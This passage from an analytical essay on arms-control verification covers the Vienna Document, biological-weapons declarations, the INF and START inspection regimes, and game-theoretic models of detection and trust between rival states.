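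Ukraine asked again in April 2021, during another build-up. Russia replied that it was not engaged in any "significant military activity" that it had to report, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) reports that Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. Most of the troops later went home, but much of their equipment stayed.

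In early 2022 Russia stopped hosting inspections and visits, citing COVID-19. Ukraine triggered the procedure again in February. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reported that on 14 February Russia gave the same answer as the year before and refused to attend any meetings. The record of the 18 February meeting, OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022), includes Ukraine's estimate that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. Even the lower troop figure was 14 times the threshold for announcing an exercise. Russia invaded six days after the meeting.

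When Russia stayed away, the Canadian delegation rightly asked what it had to hide. Russia said that its troops were exercising and had begun to leave. If so, it could easily have calmed its neighbours by giving the troops' numbers, locations and dates of return. Its refusal to do so was evidence that its plans were not peaceful.

Russia's refusal in 2022 to explain its troop build-up was weaker evidence of a coming invasion than it looks in hindsight, because Russia had dismissed the same request in 2021 and had not invaded that spring. The difference in 2022 was that it let no inspectors in. Governments could also see the build-up without the Vienna Document, since satellite images showed the troops arriving. The procedure mainly left Russia without an innocent explanation, but it could not stop an attack by a state willing to be seen preparing one.

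### The Vienna Document since the invasion

Russia withheld its military data for 2023. It argued that Czechia had suspended its own commitments towards Russia, that Ukraine was not taking part, and that any data Russia sent would reach both countries. Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, had said in August 2022 that, without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". Hernández reports that 50 of the 57 participating states had supplied their data by February 2023.

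The Russian position had hardened by June 2025. In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, Kravchenko (2025) told the other delegations that Western states had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party", which had used it for strikes. The complaint is self-serving from a government that started the war, but it is hard to dismiss. A list of bases and units can reassure rivals in peacetime, but sharing it becomes dangerous in war because it helps an enemy choose targets.

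Kravchenko also listed the notices that Western states had allegedly sent late or not at all, including two from the United States. A week later, the American delegate replied that the system's receipts showed Russia had received and opened those two notices on 14 and 27 November 2024, before they were due and more than two years into the war (Fields, 2025, *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation*).

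Belarus, Russia's ally, made some use of the Vienna Document in 2025. Before the joint Zapad exercise that September, it cut the planned number of troops from 13,000 to about 7,000 or 8,000, moved the exercise away from its western border and invited Vienna Document states, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The reduced exercise was below the thresholds for both notice and observers, so the invitation was voluntary, as under the Helsinki Final Act. American forces still rehearse the document's procedures. *USAF hosts DTRA delegates for the Vienna Document* (Talley, 2025) describes an exercise at an air base in England in November 2025.

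The document therefore remains in force, but without data from Russia, the state whose army most worries its neighbours. Russia shows little interest in repairing it. Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, who heads the Russian delegation in Vienna, questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in future arms control.

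### Declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but, unlike the Vienna Document, does not give states a right to visit. It has no inspectors, partly because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. Its parties instead agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and they expanded the exchange in 1991.

Forms under the Biological Weapons Convention are due each April. A state lists its high-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes, reports unusual outbreaks of disease, and describes its policy on publishing research. Other forms cover its laws, its vaccine plants and any offensive or defensive biological programmes since 1946. A small United Nations office collects and circulates the forms, but nobody is responsible for checking their accuracy.

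Many parties to the Biological Weapons Convention do not submit the yearly confidence-building forms. About twenty states took part in the first years, when the convention had more than a hundred parties. By the early 2010s about seventy of some 165 did so each year, and the share did not pass half until the early 2020s. Such low participation makes a missing form hard to interpret. When nearly every European state sends its military data, the others notice if one stops, but a missing biological form usually means that a small government lacks the staff or has little to report.

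A completed form could be even less informative, because a government could leave out a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine enterprise that employed thousands of scientists on weapons work. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government joined the exchange of forms in 1987, but its declarations did not disclose the programme.

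Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the deception when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. The British and American governments confronted Moscow in private, and their experts visited several institutes in 1991. The following year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia declared on its form that offensive work had continued until March 1992. Russia gave little detail about what the programme had produced or where.

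In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia set up the Trilateral process to settle the remaining doubts. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, and visits to military sites would follow. American and British experts went to former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited pharmaceutical sites in the United States and Britain. The three governments could not agree on rules for the military sites. The visits stopped, and Western experts never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

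The declaration's lack of detail contributed to this failure. An inspector can compare a plant with a detailed account of what it made and when, and ask about the differences. Without such an account, the visitors saw large production lines and had to guess what they were for. The three governments also had no agreed procedure to follow when they disagreed about access, whereas the Stockholm rules provided one for a state demanding an inspection.

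### The India–Pakistan nuclear lists

India and Pakistan have kept up a much narrower exchange through several crises. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January they exchange lists of the sites and their coordinates, so that each knows what it must not attack. They have done so every year since 1992, despite the Kargil war of 1999, the military stand-off of 2001–2002 and the air strikes of 2019. They fought again for four days in May 2025, and exchanged the lists for the 35th time on 1 January 2026.

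India and Pakistan's exchange of lists of nuclear installations has probably lasted because each state benefits from reporting honestly. Their promise not to attack covers only these installations, and a government that lists a reactor makes it harder for the other to bomb it and claim not to have known what it was. The lists are also short and secret, so sending one takes little work or political courage. A Vienna Document report, by contrast, gives a neighbour information about the forces it might have to fight.

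Neither state can check the other's list, and each has a reason to leave off a site that it thinks its rival has not found. Listing a hidden enrichment plant would protect it if the rival kept its promise not to attack, but would reveal the plant's location to the rival even if it did not. After the first exchange, analysts suspected that each country had omitted an enrichment plant. The lists are therefore poor evidence of what either country has. The agreement does not limit arsenals, and both countries have enlarged theirs. The continued exchanges show that hostile states can sustain a routine that serves them both, but they are little evidence of whether those states would accept limits.

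### What an unchecked declaration is worth

When a state declares a base or a laboratory, its rivals can look for it in satellite images, watch it for changes, ask about it and compare this year's form with last year's. But they cannot tell from the declaration whether it is complete, and the sites they fear are the ones left out. The Soviet forms could have described every listed laboratory accurately and still concealed the weapons programme.

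For the same reason, a declaration does little to help a state tell a willing rival from an opportunist. A willing rival will usually tell the truth, and an opportunist will disclose as much of the truth as it safely can, so both declarations can look plausible.

Even a false declaration is useful, because others can contradict it. If a government finds a secret weapons plant in a country that has never declared anything, that country can say the plant is a vaccine factory nobody had asked about. But if the country has signed a form listing all its vaccine factories and left this one out, it has to explain the omission. The other government can then show that something is wrong without proving everything that happens inside the plant. Each new form also commits the liar to a story that its scientists, purchases and later declarations have to fit.

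Evidence that a form is false has to come from outside the forms. Pasechnik provided it for the Soviet programme about fifteen years after Biopreparat began, and the forms did not lead him to come forward any sooner. Even then, the British and American governments kept the matter quiet for a time because they did not want to damage Gorbachev. An opportunist suffers for filing a false form only if its rivals can find out what it omitted and are prepared to act on it.

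## What formal verification involves

A declaration is worth more when rivals have the right to check it against a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built the most elaborate systems for such checks in three nuclear treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, capped the long-range weapons with which each side could reach the other's territory.

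| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 launchers and bombers | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, in use or not |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 20, later 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Resident inspectors at a missile plant | Yes | Yes | No |
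| Ended | 2019 | 2009 | 2026 |

### A limit that inspectors can count

Before inspectors can find a violation, the parties have to agree on what counts as one. The INF Treaty made this simple by setting the permitted number at zero, so a single banned missile found after the deadline would prove a breach. New START allowed each side hundreds of weapons, so it needed rules for counting them. START I had credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, while New START counted the warheads fitted to each missile. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, because the negotiators preferred an inaccurate rule that they could check. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

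In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they did not agree which warheads counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that each country could declare whatever number it liked, and that neither could break the promise before that date. New START replaced the treaty in 2011, so the limit never took effect.

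### The baseline and the running record

Each side next declares what it has and where. For the INF Treaty, the two governments listed their missiles, launchers and sites, and gave the standard length, diameter and weight of each type. American inspectors then had 60 days in July and August 1988 to visit all 133 facilities on the Soviet list, an official of their agency recalled in a National Academies Press volume. Soviet inspectors carried out 31 inspections at 21 American sites. The two sides recorded a total of 7,681 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

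A baseline soon goes out of date unless the parties report every change. Under New START, each side updated its figures twice a year and told the other when a weapon moved, entered service or left it. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could look for it. By 7 April 2022 the two countries had exchanged 23,609 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, or nearly six a day since the treaty took effect.

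Every missile and bomber under New START also carried a serial number, which the database matched to a location. An inspector who found a missile whose number was not on the base's list would have evidence of a violation without knowing how many missiles Russia had in total. Critics of the treaty noted that Russia supplied the numbers itself and could in principle have given two missiles the same one.

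### Satellites and the factory gate

Most of the information needed to check these records comes from national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other intelligence systems that work from outside the rival's territory. The United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty. In their arms control treaties since 1972, they have also promised not to interfere with each other's systems or hide treaty-limited weapons from them.

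START I went further and required each side to broadcast the data from nearly all its missile tests without encryption and to hand over the recordings. The data showed how many times a missile manoeuvred to release a warhead and therefore how many it might carry. New START counted the warheads on each missile directly, so its limits did not depend on test data. The two countries still agreed to exchange recordings from up to five launches a year. Ellen Tauscher, the American under secretary of state for arms control, described the exchange as part of confidence-building.

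Mobile missiles were hard to monitor by satellite because satellites could not watch a factory at all hours, and at a busy plant analysts struggled to tell which vehicles carried treaty-limited missiles. American inspectors therefore took up residence outside the plant at Votkinsk in July 1988, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors, according to the US government's International Information Programs. Under START I, a fence surrounded a monitored plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry a limited item had to leave through a single gate equipped with scales and measuring devices. One American found the work "very monotonous", since months could pass without a missile to inspect. The Americans left Votkinsk in December 2009 and did not return under New START.

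### Routine and challenge inspections

Inspectors were busiest while the two countries were destroying the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. American teams watched the Soviet Union eliminate 1,846 missiles, and Soviet teams watched the United States eliminate 846, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American side. The Soviet Union eliminated its last launchers in May 1991. Short-notice visits continued at a declining rate until 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

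New START reduced the twelve types of inspection under START I to two. The United States and Russia could each make ten Type One visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two visits to places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). A Type One visit combined two jobs that START I had counted as separate inspections, so the amount of inspection fell less than the number of visits did. Russia also had only about 34 sites subject to inspection, down from 60.

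On a Type One visit to a missile or submarine base, the host first declared how many re-entry vehicles sat on each deployed missile there. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it. The host could hide the design under covers, but had to cover each re-entry vehicle separately so that the inspectors could count them. The host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose and had little time to remove extra warheads, so it risked being caught if it overloaded any of them.

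Inspectors make routine visits to sites that a state has declared and challenge inspections at sites they suspect. START I allowed challenge inspections only at a few "suspect sites" that the parties had named in advance, and these counted toward the same annual quota of 15 as one kind of routine visit. New START limited inspectors to currently or formerly declared sites. After fifteen years of counting Russian missiles, American officials worried much less about a hidden stock.

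Neither START treaty let inspectors demand entry to whatever building they chose. Both relied on satellites and other intelligence to find undeclared sites, where any missile would be suspicious even if the country's total missile count was within the limit.

### What a sample can catch, and when

Inspectors see only a sample of sites. Suppose a country has declared 100 sites, five of which hide a violation, and inspectors visit 18 at random in a year. They miss all five only if every violation is among the 82 sites they leave alone. The chance that the first one is there is 82 in 100. If it is, the chance for the second is 81 in 99, and so on:

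82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96 ≈ 0.36

Random inspection is much better at exposing widespread cheating than an isolated breach. The inspectors have about a 64 per cent chance of visiting at least one site with a violation. That chance would fall to 18 per cent if only one site hid a violation and rise to 88 per cent if ten did.

The calculation favours the inspectors by assuming that they recognise a violation when they see it and that the host cannot clear it away before they arrive. Like the Vienna Document visits, the sample covers only declared sites.

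Checking individual missiles is harder still. If 50 of 500 missiles carry too many warheads, inspectors who examine ten at random have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. If only five do, the chance is about one in ten.

The 64 per cent chance also covers only one year. If the cheating continues and the inspectors draw a fresh sample each year, their chance of finding something rises to 87 per cent after two years and 95 per cent after three. That is good enough if the cheat needs a decade to gain anything important. But if the cheat needs only six months, the inspectors make nine visits in that time and have a 38 per cent chance of finding something.

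Breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit. The response window is the time a state has to act after it detects a breakout and before the breakout becomes decisive. Daley (2026) applies this concept to AI in *Proving the Negative*, writing that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning".

Negotiators can lengthen the response window by choosing the right limits. New START's cap of 800 included launchers not in use, because a country with many spare launchers could quickly add missiles to its force. START I limited each side to 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and 110 spare mobile launchers. These caps reduced what a cheat could do before its rival caught up, though they did not make cheating easier to detect.

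The payoffs from the earlier game show how much detection an opportunist needs to fear. It gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing while its rival holds back and 1 when both race. Let d be the chance that the rival discovers the cheating and responds in time, so that both end up racing. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than 3 when d is above one third. A 64 per cent chance deters this opportunist comfortably, 38 per cent barely does, and 18 per cent does not. If the prize for racing ahead alone were 10 instead of 4, d would have to exceed 78 per cent. If the rival never acts on what it finds, d is zero however good its inspectors are.

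### Disputes and responses

Many apparent violations turn out to be misunderstandings, or arise because the treaty's wording does not settle a case. The parties therefore set up a joint commission where they can raise such questions in private. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met 26 times in 13 years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection procedures. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

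If talking fails, the state that found the violation can build up its own forces to offset it or leave the treaty. Many American analysts in the Cold War doubted that their government would do either, and concluded that even well-monitored treaties were a bad bargain.

Perkovich, in *No Losers*, describes two violations that ended differently. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but later corrected the violation. Russia deployed a missile banned by the INF Treaty and did not give it up. The Obama administration first complained about the missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied any breach. The treaty's commission discussed it in November 2016 without progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

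The INF inspections had ended in 2001, so this episode is weak evidence about how well they worked. It does show that detection may not restore compliance. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have believed the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If so, the treaty would no longer have seemed like a good bargain to Russia, even without the temptation to cheat.

### The end of New START

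Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

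American officials therefore had to judge Russian compliance largely from their own intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last reported, and officials thought it might have gone over by a small number for part of the year. National technical means could rule out a large breakout but could not detect a few extra warheads inside missiles that looked the same from outside. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty either.

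New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to its central limits for another year, but the United States gave no formal answer. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Neither side has inspection rights to check such a promise. The United States wants a broader agreement that also covers China's growing arsenal, but China said in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

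On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In December the United States was still not negotiating a successor with China or Russia, Daryl Kimball wrote in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

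### Why some treaties have stronger verification

It would be natural to expect governments to demand the strictest checks on the most dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this at Uppsala University in April 2026 by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. They used six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how deep inspectors' access goes;
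- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means.

The first two variables carry the most weight, and the last two the least.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
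| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter. But Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better. The convention against biological weapons scores low even though the weapons are extremely dangerous, while Open Skies, which limits no weapons, scores twice as high. They attribute the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to insist on rigorous checks.

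This is a plausible reading of the exceptions, but the study came out of a two-day research event and did not test it statistically, and symmetry is not among the six variables. The Iran deal also fits the explanation badly, because it scores nearly as high as the INF Treaty even though inspectors checked only Iran's side of the bargain. The physical nature of the weapons could also explain part of the pattern, since missiles are much easier than biological weapons to tell from civilian equipment.

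The index's scores also depend on its weights, which users of the Uppsala group's online tool can change. The group gave national technical means a low weight, although the United States and Russia get most of their information from them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets the parties inspect one another's stations. New START's high score reflects what the treaty provided for, although no inspections took place in the nearly six years before it expired. The broad gap between the missile treaties and the biological convention is believable, but differences of a few points mean little.

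### How much verification is enough

No verification system detects every violation, so governments must decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some doubtful tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

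Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not a technical finding. The chance of catching a secret test also depended on how many tremors seismologists could not explain. In a hypothetical year with 100 unexplained tremors, one of them a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments left only ten tremors unexplained, the chances would be 30 and 70 per cent. Progress in seismology could therefore matter more than the four inspections in dispute, but each government would still have to decide whether 30 per cent was enough.

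Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, which includes a dispute over whether a state could cheat by muffling an underground test in a large cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the local geology, on whether the state could dig the cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the deception and the consequences of being caught. Measurements could show that some claims were exaggerated, but not how much risk was acceptable.

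American governments have changed their standard for verification several times. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. Reagan's officials wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch minor violations, because they thought the United States was harmed politically when the Soviet Union broke treaties at will. In practice the two standards were close. Paul Nitze, who defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unseen. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification in the Moscow Treaty, because he thought neither side had any interest in evading it.

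The State Department made the same kind of judgement about New START in January 2025. It told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance and that a possible small excess of warheads was a serious concern, but that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security. A senator who considered any excess intolerable could have accepted all the department's evidence and still rejected that conclusion.

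## Whether verification needs trust first

The missile treaties worked only because each government agreed to let its rival's inspectors in. Sceptics argue that governments able to reach such an agreement hardly need the inspectors or the limits they check. To let a rival check a limit, they say, a state has to open its bases, factories and records, and it will open them only to a rival it already trusts. But two states that trust each other have little reason to fear each other's weapons.

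### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray gave the best-known version of this argument in *House of Cards* (1992). Payne (2020) quotes his conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", which Gray called the arms control paradox, in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a tribute to Gray. Gray held that the hostility that makes two states need limits on their weapons is also "the very reason why arms control must fail". On this view, states arm because of political quarrels and ideas about war that they may have held for centuries. They may arm less if they settle the quarrel, but they cannot settle it by limiting their arms.

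In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies the paradox to the present. The United States does not need arms control with Britain or France, which share its aims. China and Russia want to end American predominance, and Trachtenberg thinks they will not limit forces they are building for that purpose. He favours keeping lines of communication open but thinks more dialogue could reveal further disagreements.

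Gray's paradox combines two obstacles, fear and opportunism. Rivals willing to accept limits may still refuse them because they fear each other, and greater trust would help them agree. Trachtenberg describes China and Russia as opportunists that would refuse limits even if they understood American intentions perfectly. If he is right, waiting for trust is pointless, and the United States has to ask whether it can make cheating unattractive.

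The sceptics' argument also has exceptions. States sometimes need to open up only a little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Limits can also be useful between states on good terms. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that agreements made in good times can reduce the danger if relations worsen. American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's missile bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea. The claim that only trusting states will open up is harder to answer, and Chinese officials and scholars defend a version of it.

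### The Chinese case for trust first

In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) says that nuclear transparency should serve "strategic mutual trust" and that each country should decide for itself what to disclose. It considers openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind at present. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the researcher Lora Saalman said that American leaders thought transparency would build confidence, while Chinese experts saw it as a by-product of strategic trust.

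Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, connects this view with the idea that a state's duties depend more on the general character of a relationship than on the details of a contract. If so, a state's attitude reveals more than a list of its weapons. Chinese experts therefore want to know whether the United States sees China as an adversary or a partner. They also attach great weight to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials give it much less weight, and no inspector could confirm it, because the same missile can be used to strike first or to retaliate.

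China has another reason for keeping its nuclear weapon numbers secret, which would apply even if its officials thought about obligations as Americans do. In *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China needed some ambiguity about its numbers to keep its deterrent effective, because it had a small arsenal and faced a hostile rival with about 6,000 warheads. A rival that knows how many missiles China has can better judge whether a surprise attack would destroy them all. This argument weakens as China's arsenal grows. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, describes the simultaneous construction of three large fields of missile silos, a break with China's earlier step-by-step modernisation.

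Zhao reports that Chinese officials increasingly told the United States that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear issues. Chinese leaders take a stable relationship to mean above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects what China calls its core interests, which include its claim to Taiwan. The United States would therefore have to concede much of what the two countries disagree about before they could discuss limits.

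This demand could express real fear, but it could also be a bargaining tactic. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that governments are tempted to trade arms control for political concessions and worry that a rival will demand more if they seem eager for a deal. A willing China and an opportunist China could both insist on trust first, so the United States can learn little from the demand alone about which one it faces.

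Lu (2012), in *Military Transparency involving China and the United States*, uses European history to defend the Chinese order, in which trust comes before openness. Lu, an officer at China's National Defense University, accepts that mistrust drove the Cold War rivals to negotiate. But Lu concludes that trust came first, because they negotiated over confidence-building measures before they signed agreements that required openness. However, negotiations come before any agreement, even when the parties don't trust each other, so this sequence shows only that the rivals were willing to talk.

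China has also been more flexible in practice than its statements suggest. Gallagher finds that Chinese security experts agree verification is an integral part of arms control treaties, though they may reject the same disclosures as a stand-alone gesture. In the 1990s China accepted that the treaty banning nuclear tests needed both remote monitoring and on-site inspections. Fu (2020), in *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference*, called for new talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. In the Kommersant interview, Fu gave the gap between the arsenals as the reason China would not join American–Russian nuclear talks.

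In 1997, China also accepted verified limits on its conventional forces near its borders with Russia and three Central Asian states. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, point out that China's relations with Russia were considerably worse then than they later became. However, the example is weaker evidence than it appears that verification can come before trust, because relations were already improving and the five states had signed a confidence-building agreement the year before. China also disclosed nothing about its nuclear missiles. Still, these examples suggest that its leaders object most strongly to giving away information without a binding commitment in return.

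### How detection lowers the trust a state needs

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals can limit arms without first trusting each other. A state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access, and if monitoring is good enough, the rival will catch any cheating at once and respond. There is then "no need for trust", and it does not matter whether either side wants to overturn the existing order.

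In their model, one state may secretly try to build a weapon while the other watches. Each attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees the weapon. If the attempt fails, the watcher still notices it with probability τ. The chance that an attempt comes to light in a given period is therefore

λ + τ(1 − λ).

Suppose λ is 0.1. If the arming state keeps inspectors out and τ is 0.2, the total is 0.28. If it lets them in and τ rises to 0.8, the total is 0.82. But 0.1 of each total is the chance of discovering the cheat after it has its weapon. The chance of catching an attempt before it succeeds, while the other side still has time to act, rises from 0.18 to 0.72.

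The payoffs used earlier for willing and opportunist states show how much trust detection can replace. As before, d is the chance of catching a cheat in time, after which both sides race. Let p now be the chance that the rival will hold back, whatever its motive. A willing state that holds back gets 3 if its rival does the same. If the rival cheats, the state gets 1 when it catches the cheating and 0 when it does not, for an average of d. Holding back is therefore worth

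3p + (1 − p)d.

If the willing state cheats instead, it gets 2 against a rival that holds back, or 1 if the rival catches it. Against a rival that is also racing it gets 1. Cheating is worth

p(2 − d) + (1 − p).

The state does at least as well by holding back when

p ≥ (1 − d)/2.

A one-in-five chance of detection lowers the threshold from one half to 0.4. The willing state that raced earlier because it put p at 0.4 would now have just enough confidence to hold back.

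An opportunist needs more persuading to hold back. The earlier threshold of one third for d assumed it was certain that its rival would hold back. If it is less certain, p must be at least (1 − d)/(2d) for it to hold back too.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Chance of the rival's restraint that a willing state needs | Chance of the rival's restraint that an opportunist needs |
|---|---|---|
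| 0 | 50% | Races regardless |
| 20% | 40% | Races regardless |
| One third | 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 64% | 18% | 28% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% |

The 64 per cent row uses the chance, calculated earlier, that 18 random inspections would find at least one of five violations among 100 sites.

When d is above one third, verification turns an opportunist's Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. A state no longer has to find out which type of rival it faces, but each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. Two states with good inspectors could still both race if each expected the other to race.

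According to Egel and Vaynman, this expectation requires a state to judge that its rival sees benefits in the deal, but not that the rival would comply out of goodwill. The state may be able to judge this from what an arms race would cost the rival. It still has to estimate how tempting cheating is, because a bigger gain from racing ahead calls for a higher chance of detection. Without this estimate, it does not know how much verification it needs.

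The calculation also depends on three assumptions. The first is that detection comes early enough for a response. Coe and Vaynman's model uses short periods, so a secret programme usually advances only a little before the other side can react, but a fast-moving programme could finish before then.

The second assumption is that governments believe the finding and that it is correct. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors can miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state. If false alarms instead destroyed one in ten agreements that both sides were keeping, the average value of mutual restraint would fall from 3 to 2.8, and d would have to exceed 40 per cent before an opportunist would hold back.

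The third assumption, that access has no drawbacks for the inspected state, is often false. Coe and Vaynman conclude that arms control is rare mainly because the access that proves compliance can also expose a state to attack.

### Trust in the rival, the inspectors and oneself

People who say that verification needs trust may mean trust in the rival, in the inspectors, or in their own government's ability to respond to a violation.

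Good verification greatly reduces the need to trust a rival, because it makes cheating unattractive whatever the rival intends. Some doubt can remain about whether the rival's leaders can deliver what they promise. If generals were running a secret programme, inspectors might find it, but the resulting crisis would still threaten a deal that both sides' leaders wanted to keep.

Both sides need to trust the inspectors. The inspecting state has to believe that its inspectors would recognise and report a violation, and the host has to believe that they are not gathering targets for an attack. Egel and Vaynman write that if the two sides use an outside body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), both must trust it to detect violations and to keep their secrets. In the test-ban talks, China raised the related concern that it would depend heavily on the international monitoring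 system, while the United States could also check the results against its own extensive intelligence.

Shared monitoring can make a finding more believable. Egel and Vaynman note that a government can show treaty data to allies and adversaries without revealing its own spies or satellites. This may make it easier to win support for a response.

A state must also be confident that it could respond to cheating. If its legislature would block any countermeasure, or if it has no weapons in reserve, detecting the cheating will not help it much. Negotiators can make a response easier, as they did in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which let other parties restore sanctions without first leaving the agreement.

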